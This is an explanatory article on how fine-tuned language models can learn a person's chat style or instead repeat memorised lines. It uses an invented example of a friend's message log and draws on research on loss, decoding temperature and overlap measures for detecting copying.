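# Learning a conversational style versus repeating memorised lines in fine-tuned language models

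## The difference between speaking in a style and repeating lines

A language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a large body of writing. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For example, a model can be fine-tuned on a person's messages, emails or interviews to make it write like them. The model may learn how the person talks and apply that style to subjects they never mentioned. It may also repeat the person's own sentences, whether or not they suit the conversation. Both can seem convincing at first because both sound like the person.

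In an invented example, someone fine-tunes a model on 1,000 replies from Nora's past year of messaging friends, pairing each reply with the messages that came before it. The messages cover work, trains, cooking and a friend's van, but not bees. Nora writes in lower case, rarely uses a full stop and averages about ten words a reply. She tends to answer a plan with a dry question, often starting with "ok so". In 20 of the 1,000 replies she writes "bold strategy", always after a friend has announced something clearly unwise.

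A friend now tells the model that a neighbour is giving away a beehive, and asks whether to take it. Here are three replies the model might generate:

- "ok so what happens if they just leave"
- "honestly take it, worst case you sell it in march"
- "bold strategy, bees. let me know how the bold strategy goes"

The question about the bees leaving is a new sentence, and it responds to the plan the way Nora usually responds to other people's plans. The advice to sell in March repeats word for word what she once wrote about the van, but it fits a beehive well enough that nobody could recognise it as a copy without searching the log. The "bold strategy" reply is also a new sentence, but it uses a favourite phrase twice when the friend has not yet decided on anything.

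*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on individual people's message histories, using 500 examples, 4,000 examples or a person's full history up to a cap. Acquaintances then chatted for three minutes with either the model or the real person. They judged the best version, which also had a system for looking up the person's memories, to be the real person in 44% of conversations, compared with 71% for the real people. The experiment did not measure copying, so the model may have passed by writing new sentences in the person's style or by repeating lines from their messages.

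### How the model arrives at a reply

The model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program adds one token to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may rate "cat" as more probable than "chair" or "moon". The model computes these probabilities using its weights, a large collection of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are not a list of sentences to look up, although they can encode some sentences exactly.

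Fine-tuning on Nora's log changes the weights to make her actual words more probable. The loss measures progress. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token Nora used. A token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 and one with probability 0.95 adds 0.05. An epoch is one full pass through the 1,000 replies, and a training run may include several.

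A falling training loss is ambiguous, however. The model may have learned that Nora opens with "ok so" and skips full stops, which makes all her replies more probable, including ones outside the training set. Or it may have memorised her ten-word reply to one message about a van. Held-out text, such as another 100 of Nora's replies that were never used in training, helps to separate these cases. Learning her style lowers the loss on those replies too, but memorising the van reply does not. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the model is overfitting, which can happen without any copying in its output.

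The rule for picking tokens also affects how often a chatbot repeats itself, even when what the model has learned stays the same. Most chat systems use sampling, a weighted random draw, so the same question can get different answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Suppose "ok" has a 15% chance of opening the reply about the beehive and no other token is more likely. Sampling will open with "ok" in about 15 of 100 attempts, and greedy decoding will do so in all 100.

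### What a style consists of

Nora's style is not a set of sentences. It is better to think of it as a distribution: the probabilities with which she would give each possible reply in each context, as far as they depend on manner rather than content. A rough formula separates the two parts:

P(reply | context) = P(content | context) × P(wording | content, context)

Nora's opinion of the beehive idea belongs to the first factor, while the lower case, the "ok so" opening and the missing full stop belong to the second, the style distribution. The two factors overlap when she answers a plan with a dry question, which is partly a choice of what to say and partly a choice of how to say it. Most humour is hard to separate for the same reason.

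A person's conversational style combines reply length, openings, punctuation, vocabulary, jokes and turn-taking. In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recorded ten people who each messaged two partners over about three weeks. The messages were full of typos, slang and abbreviations such as "imo" and "dunno". People sent an average of 2.31 messages in a row before the other person answered, and in one case 68. A model that always sends one tidy paragraph would miss this habit of sending several messages in a row, even if its vocabulary were perfect.

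Style also includes less visible features. According to *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary* (2021), function words (such as "the" and "but") and short sequences of letters work well for identifying authors, and individual variation is consistent in texts as short as 100 tokens. People don't usually think of these features as someone's typical lines, which is one reason a model can reproduce a manner without reproducing a line. However, 100 tokens is roughly ten of Nora's replies, so a single reply is often too short to judge for style.

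Most people also write in more than one style. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, modelled 40,000 authors from Reddit, novels, mailing lists and Wikipedia. They represented each text as a point in a space where texts in similar styles lie close together, then found how many clusters best predicted each author's further texts. One cluster was enough for 21% of authors, while 61% needed two to four and 18% needed five or more. Every text had at least 100 words, so these percentages do not apply to chat replies, but people probably vary their style there too. If Nora teases old friends and writes carefully to a colleague, a model that learns only the average of the two will write in a style she never uses.

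Lee and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning moves a model towards a speaker's manner. They trained the model on one of a speaker's two conversations, then asked it to write the speaker's next message in the other. The model's agreement with the speaker on whether to ask a clarifying or follow-up question rose from 0.40 to 0.62, while word overlap with the real message stayed at 0.14. So a model can get closer to how someone converses without getting closer to their exact words. However, the test compared the model's output with the real next message, not with the training conversation, so it does not rule out that the model copied lines from training.

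### From copied lines to new wording

Between an exact copy and a new sentence lie several intermediate cases. The beehive question can illustrate all of them.

| Form | Possible reply | Relation to Nora's log |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | "honestly take it, worst case you sell it in march" | Matches her reply about the van word for word |
| Near-copy | "honestly take them, worst case you sell them in march" | The same line with two words changed |
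| Template reuse | "honestly try it, worst case you give them back in june" | The same sentence pattern filled with other words |
| Verbal tic | "bold strategy, bees. let me know how the bold strategy goes" | A favourite phrase that the friend's message did not call for |
| New wording in the learned style | "ok so what happens if they just leave" | Her manner in a sentence the log does not contain |

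A search for exact matches finds only the top row. Lemley and Cooper also count close variants as memorised text, such as a passage where a semicolon replaces a comma. A common way to catch such variants, described in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), is to count the edits that turn the output into the training text, divide by the length, and choose a cut-off. The near-copy in the table differs from the van line in two words out of ten, a distance of 0.2. The template reply is further away, so the cut-off could miss it, although a reader who knew the van line would recognise it at once.

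Verbal tics have to be judged differently. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurring expression or pattern with only a weak tie to what the conversation needs at that point. The paper doesn't rely on raw counts alone, because technical terms have to recur and reassurance can suit a personal disclosure. It covers general-purpose assistants, but its definition also works for Nora's model. A single "bold strategy" reply proves little, so showing that the phrase is a tic requires evidence from many conversations.

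Exact matches are not always copies either. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, checked model outputs against complete training corpora and found that, when the prompts were ordinary sentences, most full matches were short outputs such as "Thank you!". The prompts themselves did not appear in full in the corpora, but they shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with them on average. Nora's log has perhaps 10,000 words, compared with billions to trillions of tokens in those corpora, so accidental matches with it should be much shorter. But chat consists largely of short replies like "haha no", which will match something in almost anyone's log.

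### People repeat themselves

Nora's log contains repetition before any model is involved. Wright (2017), in *Using word n-grams to identify authors and idiolects*, studied the emails of 176 employees of the energy company Enron, looking for sequences of consecutive words (n-grams) that could identify a writer. One lawyer there repeatedly wrote "please review and let's discuss", according to TechRadar's *Just two words can identify the author of an email*. Wright also reviews earlier work by other linguists, including Mollin, who found 25 word pairs truly typical of Tony Blair, such as "entirely understand" and "absolutely committed", and Barlow, who compared six White House press secretaries and found that each used common word sequences at consistent rates.

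Linguists explain this by entrenchment, in which repeated use turns a phrase into a unit that a speaker can produce whole. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes the linguist Nini's version of this idea, in which people store language in chunks that range from clusters of letters to phrases and half-filled sentence patterns. Each person's stock of chunks differs because each person's experience of language differs. On this account, some template reuse is part of a human style, so if Nora herself often writes "honestly X, worst case Y", a model of her should too.

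Repetition alone is therefore not a fault, since a faithful model has to use a catchphrase about as often as the speaker does. A model is parroting when it repeats wording from the training set clearly more often than the speaker would. Nora writes "bold strategy" in 2% of her replies, so the model should use it about four times in 200 replies. Using it sixty times would be parroting, but never using it would also be suspicious, because a model with a 2% rate has only about a 2% chance of leaving it out of all 200 replies. Shi and colleagues removed examples with repetitive phrases from their training data, which is a sensible precaution but may also remove some of what makes a person recognisable.

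A model can also use the phrase at the right overall rate but in the wrong places. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 replies in the log respond to an announced plan, and Nora uses the phrase in 20 of those and nowhere else. A model that adds it to 2% of all replies at random matches her overall rate but misses her habit of using it only in response to plans. Held-out replies can supply both the overall rate and the rate in replies to plans. A test for copying can use the rate at which held-out replies match the training log as its baseline.

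### Storing, completing and producing a line

Even if the model chats for a month without sending the line about selling the van in March, the line may still be in its weights. Lemley and Cooper describe memorisation as a property of the model's probabilities, where training has made one sequence far more probable than its alternatives, like a die loaded to land on 3 in 95% of rolls. The probabilities of the tokens multiply over a sentence. If each of the roughly 11 tokens in the van line has a probability of 0.95 given the tokens before it, the whole line has a probability of about 57%. At 0.3 per token, it falls below two in a million.

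Researchers mostly cannot find stored sentences by inspecting a model's weights, so they look for them in its outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) argues that if a model reproduces a piece of training text, that text must be in the model. A line's absence from the outputs does not prove that it is absent from the weights, because researchers may not have tried the right prompt, or a filter in the chat service may have blocked the line.

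The usual test for memorisation is to give the model the beginning of a training text and see whether it supplies the rest. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes two versions. One checks whether the model's continuation matches the original exactly, and the other measures the probability that it will. For Nora's model, the prompt can be the start of her reply, "honestly take it, worst", or the friend's message about the van, since training paired that message with her reply.

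A model's ability to complete a line is a poor guide to how often it will produce that line unprompted. Suppose a reply about the beehive has a 1 in 200 chance of opening with "honestly take it", and the rest of the van line follows that opening 90% of the time. The model passes the completion test easily, yet sends the full line in only about one in 220 such replies. The completion rate matters for Nora's privacy, which is at risk if anyone can draw her messages out of the model, while a friend who wants the bot to talk like her will care about what it sends in ordinary conversation.

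Barmina and colleagues measured this gap in three models by counting outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training corpus. These made up 9.0% to 13.6% of outputs when the prompt was the opening of a training document, and 0.4% to 2.8% when it was an ordinary sentence. With no prompt, the range was 1.9% to 41.4%, and much of the matching text was boilerplate such as licences, code and formulaic notices. An empty prompt is therefore a poor stand-in for a conversation in which nobody asks for the line. The models had no conversational fine-tuning, and few of Nora's replies are close to 50 tokens long, so the differences between the three settings are more informative for her case than the percentages themselves.

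Chatbots sometimes copy text in ordinary use. Aerni and colleagues' *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) found text identical to web pages in real, harmless conversations with chatbots. Most outputs contained little such text, but a few contained long stretches. Expository writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing.

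With casual chat, there may be less difference between a model completing a memorised line when tested and producing it in normal use. Few people happen to type the opening of a novel, but friends often ask "how was your weekend". If that exact message is in Nora's log, a friend who asks the question gives the model the same cue as a deliberate completion test.

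## Why the same training can produce either result

Fine-tuning on Nora's log lowers one number, the average loss over her N replies:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(reply | context)

p(reply | context) is the probability the model gives to the reply Nora sent. Its negative logarithm is the sum of the token losses in that reply, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Friends' messages appear only as context, so the model learns to predict Nora's words and not theirs. The formula has no term for style or copying.

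### What minimises the training loss

If no two contexts in the log are the same, each has exactly one reply. The minimum training loss is then zero, and the model reaches it by reciting the log, giving the logged reply a probability of 1 in every context. A model that gives some probability to other things Nora might have said has a higher training loss.

Now suppose that five friends sent "how was your weekend" out of the blue, and Nora answered each of them differently. The same context now has five equally frequent replies. The model minimises its average loss by giving each reply a probability of 0.2, for a loss of ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. Giving one reply 0.6 and the others 0.1 each raises the loss to 1.94. Varied replies in the log therefore rule out a model with a single stock answer, but they do not guarantee new wording, because the model can spread its probability by picking at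 random from five memorised lines.

The training loss equals the entropy of the replies in the dataset, given their contexts, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the dataset. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) gives this rule for next tokens, and the same algebra holds for whole replies. Training cannot change the entropy. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model matches the frequencies in every context.

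A real model gets close to this minimum but never reaches it, because the function that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. With two candidate tokens, a gap of 5 between their scores gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.993 and a loss of 0.0067. A gap of 10 cuts the loss to 0.00005. According to *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026), training with this loss keeps widening such gaps, whereas a margin-based loss stops once the gap is large enough. Extra epochs can therefore keep raising the probability of Nora's logged words long after the model ranks them first.

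Whether contexts repeat depends largely on their length, since a phrase of a few words recurs often and a full page almost never does. Thrampoulidis considers a dataset with only one next token per context essentially improbable, because contexts recur in a vast training set. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), however, found that nearly all contexts in batches of web documents were unique. If each example made from Nora's log includes the previous twenty messages, almost every context is unique, but if it includes only the last message, a context such as "how was your weekend" can appear several times.

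Nora could also have replied in other ways, but the log records only what she said on one occasion, so it shows less variety than she is capable of. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) attributes the small number of tokens seen after each context partly to sampling and partly to real limits on what can follow.

### What decides the replies in new contexts

Minimising the loss determines what the model does in contexts from the log, which don't include the beehive. Of two models with the same near-zero training loss, one could answer the beehive question with a new dry question and the other with the van line. Thrampoulidis notes that a large model can have infinitely many weight settings that minimise the loss. He works out which one training approaches in a simplified model where only the last layer learns, but the result does not directly apply to a chatbot whose other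 layers also change. In practice, the replies in new contexts depend on the pretrained model, the size of the updates and the number of epochs.

A model is likely to learn style first because this lowers the total loss much more than memorising a single line. As a rough example, suppose the pretrained model gives a 10% chance to a lower-case opening, and fine-tuning raises it to 95%. This lowers the loss by about 2.25 nats per reply, or 2,250 nats across the log, and all 1,000 examples push the weights in the same direction. Memorising the van line can lower the loss by at most about 25 nats, if its 11 tokens start with a typical probability of 0.1 each.

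Learning the style can only reduce the loss up to a point, though. Once the model has learned the lower case, the openings and the missing full stops, each reply might still have a loss of 15 nats, or 15,000 nats across 1,000 replies. Most of that remains because nobody could have predicted what Nora would say about the van, and only memorising can remove it. So the longer training continues, the more of the remaining improvement has to come from memorising, although a model can memorise a line early if the log contains it many times.

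The size of the updates depends partly on which weights can change. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. This restricts how the model can change but doesn't rule out memorising, because 64 such corrections still contain about 4 million numbers, while Nora's log has 10,000 words.

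The result also depends on the learning rate, which scales each update, and the number of updates. With a batch size of 32, one epoch over 1,000 replies takes 32 updates, so three epochs take 96 and fifteen take 480.

### Why a reciter does badly on held-out replies

Held-out replies are new draws from Nora's own probabilities. For each reply, the model's loss splits into two parts:

−log p_model = −log p_Nora + log(p_Nora / p_model)

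Averaging over her contexts and replies gives an identity:

expected held-out loss = entropy of Nora's replies + KL divergence of the model from Nora

The entropy is the part of the loss that even a perfect model of Nora would still have. The divergence is the extra loss from differing from her, and it grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to something she often says, as a reciter does.

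Suppose Nora has five equally likely answers to "how was your weekend", but the log contains only one of them.

| Model | Training loss on the logged reply | Expected loss on new replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reciter: 0.96 on the logged reply, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.04 | 3.69 |
| Accurate model: 0.2 on each of the five | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The reciter has a much lower training loss than the accurate model, but its expected loss on held-out replies is 2.08 nats higher. If it gave each of the other four replies a probability of 0.0001, its expected held-out loss would rise to about 7.4 nats. A single held-out loss is hard to interpret because no one knows the entropy of Nora's replies. But if two models are tested on the same held-out replies, the entropy cancels, and we can use the difference between their losses to estimate which model is closer to her.

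However, a high held-out loss does not prove that a model copies, because overconfidence in new wording that Nora would not have chosen can also raise the loss. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and answers to turn it into an assistant. As training continued, its held-out perplexity (the exponential of the average token loss) rose, but so did ChatGPT's grades for its answers. They trained for 15 epochs and chose versions from between the fifth and tenth by judging answers to 50 prompts. The grades measured helpfulness, so they cannot be used to tell whether the answers copied anything. A high held-out loss also need not mean copying in hyperfitting, where a model trains on a small dataset until its training loss is close to zero.

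### How little a pretrained model may need to change

A pretrained model has already seen a lot of informal writing, including lower-case messages and dry questions, so it does not have to learn how to write them from Nora's log. Fine-tuning may only need to make such replies more likely.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested a similar idea on assistants. They generated answers from a fine-tuned assistant with greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the assistant's next token. For Llama-2, 77.7% of the tokens were also the pretrained model's top-ranked token, and 92.2% were among its top three. Across three pairs of models, 5% to 7% of tokens ranked lower than third. Many of these were stylistic, such as "However" and "Thank", and the differences were largest near the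 start of the answer. *Nudging* (2024) found that pretrained and fine-tuned models disagreed more often where the pretrained model was uncertain.

These percentages may overstate how closely the pretrained model matches the assistant. The pretrained model always saw the opening that the assistant had written, which made the next words easier to predict, and it might rarely have started that way by itself. Still, Lin and colleagues got much of the same behaviour without changing any weights, by putting a short instruction and three example answers in the prompt.

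Zhou and colleagues had already proposed a strong version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training as an assistant teaches it which formats to use with people. Their evidence was LIMA's performance after training on only 1,000 examples. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of comparisons. The style also carried over to new kinds of request. On 20 prompts with no training example of a related format, 45% of LIMA's answers were excellent and 20% failed, compared with 50% and 12% on a general set of 50 prompts.

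*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant comparison, because it used the same data for both full and low-rank fine-tuning. It measured how far each model's token probabilities moved from the pretrained model's. In one comparison using Llama-2 with 7 billion weights, low-rank fine-tuning gave a divergence of 0.48 in the first 5% of each sentence and 0.13 in the rest. Full fine-tuning gave 1.08 and 0.59, so that model had changed throughout. The low-rank model had mainly learned how to begin sentences and which style words to use, and this hardly changed with 52 or even 326 times more data.

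One of their examples shows both results from a single dataset. Asked what causes the northern lights, the fully fine-tuned model instead explained when and where people can see them. Its answer nearly copied a training answer about the best viewing places, including the months and the need for clear weather. The low-rank model correctly answered that the solar wind interacts with the Earth's magnetic field. In the Nora example, the first model's mistake would be like sending the van line to a friend who asked about something else.

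The broader evidence for copying is weaker. Ghosh and colleagues took the words in the fully fine-tuned model's answers that began with a strongly shifted token, and found about 81% of them in the training data. But a dataset of 52,000 examples contains most ordinary words, so the 81% figure needs a baseline from text the model did not produce. The two methods also used the same learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from the number of adjustable weights or from how far they moved.

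### Where the superficial alignment claim falls short

Most of the dispute concerns knowledge and reasoning. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned models on mathematics and on questions that take several steps to answer. Errors in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more data. A model trained on 1,000 general examples from LIMA solved 14.7% of the mathematics problems, while one trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", but their results support its claim about style.

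Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate that part. They trained only a pretrained model's last layer, which turns its internal representation into token scores, to imitate an assistant. This recovered an average of 58% of the assistant's gain in mathematics and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. The match was nearly perfect for about the first 10 tokens of an answer and worse later. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which covers reasoning and mathematics, also found that many of the token changes from ordinary fine-tuning concerned what to say as well as how to say it. Fine-tuning changed more tokens than a form of reinforcement learning did.

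In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how superficial adaptation is by the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a chosen level of performance. The program can contain compressed training examples, a prompt or new weights. A program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised a pretrained model with 32 billion weights to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. The pretrained models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% before adaptation. Reaching the highest scores took far longer programs, so whether adaptation is superficial depends on the level of performance required.

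A model that has learned only a small amount of information may still have memorised lines, though. Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2 gives the number of bits needed to store the text using the model's predictions. The van line has a loss of 25 nats, so it takes about 36 bits, and 1,000 similar replies would take about 4.5 kilobytes. A few kilobytes could therefore hold either a description of Nora's habits or her entire log.

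These experiments also apply only partly to conversation. They mostly concern the style of a helpful assistant, which is much more uniform than one person's way of joking with friends. Their answers are long enough to have an opening distinct from the rest. Chen and colleagues found the first 10 tokens easiest to restyle, but Nora's replies average about ten words, so those tokens can make up nearly the whole message. A change that affects only the opening of an assistant's answer could therefore produce an entire line in her chat.

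### How decoding can make a good model sound like a parrot

Suppose fine-tuning has gone perfectly. When a friend is running late, Nora opens with "classic" in 40% of her replies and with each of six other words in 10%, and the model has learned exactly these probabilities. What a friend sees still depends on the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less varied. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

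p_T(token) = p(token)^(1/T) / Σ p(other)^(1/T)

The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate token, including the one in the numerator. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the formula squares each probability, so "classic" gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 0.73.

| Decoding | "classic" | Each of the six others |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
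| Temperature 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |

At temperature 0.5, the model uses the word nearly twice as often as Nora does. The effect compounds over a phrase. If three consecutive tokens each have a probability of 0.4 against six alternatives at 0.1 each, the chance of that exact sequence rises from 6% at temperature 1 to 38% at 0.5. A friend would reasonably conclude that the model had learned a few lines rather than a style, even though its probabilities matched Nora's.

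Fine-tuning can narrow the range of replies too. In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) generated several answers to each prompt and measured how much their wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. On a set of short prompts, low-rank fine-tuning raised the overlap for all six models they tested. For a 12-billion-weight Mistral model, it rose from 12.7 to 44.5. They attribute the loss of variety to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new data and losing some of what it learned in pretraining. Using another training loss, GEM, reduced the Mistral model's overlap to 27.7. They show that GEM is equivalent to applying the usual loss to a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, which lets the model's own probabilities stay more spread out.

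This experiment measured how much the model's answers overlapped with each other, not with the training data, so it does not measure parroting. Nora's friends would also want some narrowing, because a pretrained model can answer like thousands of different people, and a model of Nora should vary only as much as she does.

Sampling at temperature 1 and comparing the result with held-out replies helps separate the effect of decoding from that of training. If the model opens with "classic" 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 73% in the chat app, the app's settings cause the increase. If it already does so 73% of the time at temperature 1, the problem is in the model's probabilities.

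Lowering the temperature can also make some kinds of repetition less likely. The van line needs the opening "honestly take it", which had only a 1 in 200 chance in the beehive conversation. Greedy decoding would choose a more probable opening and never produce the line. A low temperature can therefore make a model overuse a common phrase while hiding a memorised line that sampling at a higher temperature would occasionally reveal.

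## Testing whether outputs copy the training text

A test for copying measures how much the model's replies overlap with the training log. The baseline is the overlap between Nora's held-out replies and the same log, which shows how much overlap is normal for her.

### Four measures of overlap

N-gram novelty, the oldest of the common measures, is the share of word sequences in the output that never occur in the training text. Suppose the model writes "honestly take them, worst case you sell them in march", the near-copy of Nora's line about the van. Ignoring punctuation, it has eight three-word sequences, or trigrams. Two of them, "worst case you" and "case you sell", are in the van line and six are new, so its trigram novelty against that line is 75%. Novelty rises with sequence length, from near zero for single words to near 100% for ten-word sequences, so testers usually plot it for a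 range of lengths.

A second measure is the longest match, the longest run of consecutive words in an output that also appears in the training text. For the near-copy, this is "worst case you sell", which is four words long. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides this length by the length of the shorter text to get a ratio. A ratio suits chat because replies vary widely in length, but it also gives "haha no" a perfect score whenever the log contains that phrase.

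BLEU, a score that researchers first used for machine translation, combines several lengths at once. It takes the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference text, and multiplies them:

BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The penalty applies only when the output is shorter than the reference. To test for copying, the program scores each output against every training passage of similar length and keeps the highest result. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) used both this measure and the longest match, and ran them on the untuned models for comparison. They found overlaps of more than 10 tokens in fewer than 2% of the hyperfitted models' texts.

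The table compares four possible replies with the van line, "honestly take it, worst case you sell it in march". The last column gives the edit distance in words, divided by the length of the longer text.

| Reply | New trigrams | Longest match | BLEU | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The van line itself | 0% | 10 words | 1.00 | 0 |
| "honestly take it, worst case you sell it in april" | 13% | 9 words | 0.88 | 0.10 |
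| "honestly take them, worst case you sell them in march" | 75% | 4 words | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| "honestly try it, worst case you give them back in june" | 78% | 4 words | 0.26 | 0.45 |

The first two measures barely distinguish the near-copy in the third row from the looser reply in the fourth. BLEU also depends heavily on which word changes. Replacing the last word of the van line lowers the score to 0.88, but replacing the fifth lowers it to 0.66, because more of the word sequences BLEU counts include a middle word. A reply of two or three words contains no four-word sequence, so the standard formula cannot score it.

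The fourth measure, the completion test, starts from the training text instead of the model's ordinary replies. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models built for studying memorisation, prompts a model with the first 50 tokens of a passage and compares the next 100 it generates with the original. It scores the continuation by exact match and by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Unrelated texts also share some words in the same order, so a ROUGE-L score above zero is weak evidence of copying. In the tests of *Apertus* (2025), an open language model, unrelated books scored about 0.18, and so did the model's continuations of books from its training data.

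A model that samples may complete the line on some attempts and not on others. Xiong and colleagues describe a definition that allows for this, in which a text counts as extractable if the probability of it appearing at least once in n attempts is p or more. The van line came up in about one in 220 replies to the beehive question, so a single attempt would probably miss it, while 200 attempts would have a 60% chance of producing it at least once.

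A completion can also match because the ending was easy to guess. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) controls for this with a second model that did not have the same training exposure to the text. The main model completed 1.6% of the Python functions almost word for word (a BLEU score of 0.75 or more), but the second model did the same for 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were matched by the main model and not by the second. For Nora, the natural control is the pretrained model before fine-tuning. If it also continues "let me know how it" with "goes", that completion is not evidence that the fine-tuned model memorised her log.

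### Why match length can mislead

A match of twelve tokens may be strong evidence of copying or hardly any, depending on how predictable the tokens are. Token probabilities multiply, so if each of the twelve has a probability of 0.3, the chance of that exact continuation is 0.3¹², or about 5 in 10 million. If each has a probability of 0.9, the chance is 0.9¹², or 28%. Probabilities that high are typical of stock phrases and legal notices, which a model can reproduce without having memorised any one document.

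These figures apply to one specified continuation, however, and a search looks for a match anywhere in the log. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, derive a limit for this case. If no token has a probability above q, then

P(a sequence of n tokens matches somewhere) ≤ C × qⁿ

where C is the number of tokens in the training text. Nora's log has about 11,000 tokens, so with q = 0.3 and n = 12 the limit is about 0.6%. For the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens, the same formula gives a number far above 1 and rules nothing out. On a slightly looser assumption about how predictable text is, Merrill and colleagues' method implies that almost all sequences of 23 or more tokens should be new even against the Pile. The same assumption gives about nine tokens for Nora's log, so a much shorter match is informative there.

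A tester can measure how surprising a match is by scoring the matched words with a model that never saw the log. Twelve tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total loss of 1.3 nats, while twelve at 0.3 have 14.4. But a phrase that is improbable in general English may be one that Nora writes every week, and the tester can only find that out by checking her held-out replies.

### The self-repetition baseline

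McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) introduced the use of held-out text as a baseline in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, along with a set of tests called RAVEN. They trained three models on 103 million words of Wikipedia and also tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on web pages. Each model continued 1,000 openings from text outside its training set. The baseline was the human text that originally followed each opening, so the model and human continuations had the same subjects and starting points.

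In the Wikipedia models' text, 2% to 3% of two-word sequences were new, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17% to 22% and 31%. Above six words, the models' text had a higher share of new sequences than the human text. This suggests that the models mostly kept to familiar short word combinations but did not usually build their text from long copied passages.

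However, GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words, which hardly affect an average over a million generated words. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models copy text at this length when it occurs many times in training. The Wikipedia data had 159 articles about a yearly rowing race, which shared many sentences. One 100-word sequence occurred 56 times in the data, and all three models reproduced it. An average should therefore be reported with the longest individual matches, because one long private message in the output could matter more to Nora than a small shift in her trigram results.

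### When the baseline is contaminated

Merrill and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale with Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, and found a problem with the baseline. They took 500 documents from the Pile's validation set, which is supposed to be separate from the training text. They found that 25.0% of the documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training set, 13.6% shared one of 100 tokens, and 2.4% matched a training passage for all 1,000 tokens. Human writers rarely produce the same 50 tokens independently, so many of these documents were probably duplicates or contained boilerplate.

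Compared with this validation set, the largest Pythia model looked more original at every length. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that it did not copy more than people do. Merrill and colleagues then switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was collected, and the result for long sequences changed direction:

| Sequence length | New in Pythia's text | New in later human text |
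|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

For sequences longer than four tokens, the model's text was less novel than human text. The caption of the paper's main graph says the opposite, but the percentages, the abstract and the conclusion all support this finding.

McCoy and colleagues found the reverse for both short and long sequences. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and datasets may explain the difference, and their own results partly support this. At each token, they measured the longest stretch of text ending there that also occurs in the training corpus. The average was 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model, 4.7 for human text and 6.2 for the largest Pythia model. Contamination may also have contributed to the difference, because the earlier baselines came from the same collections as the training data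 and could have shared passages with it.

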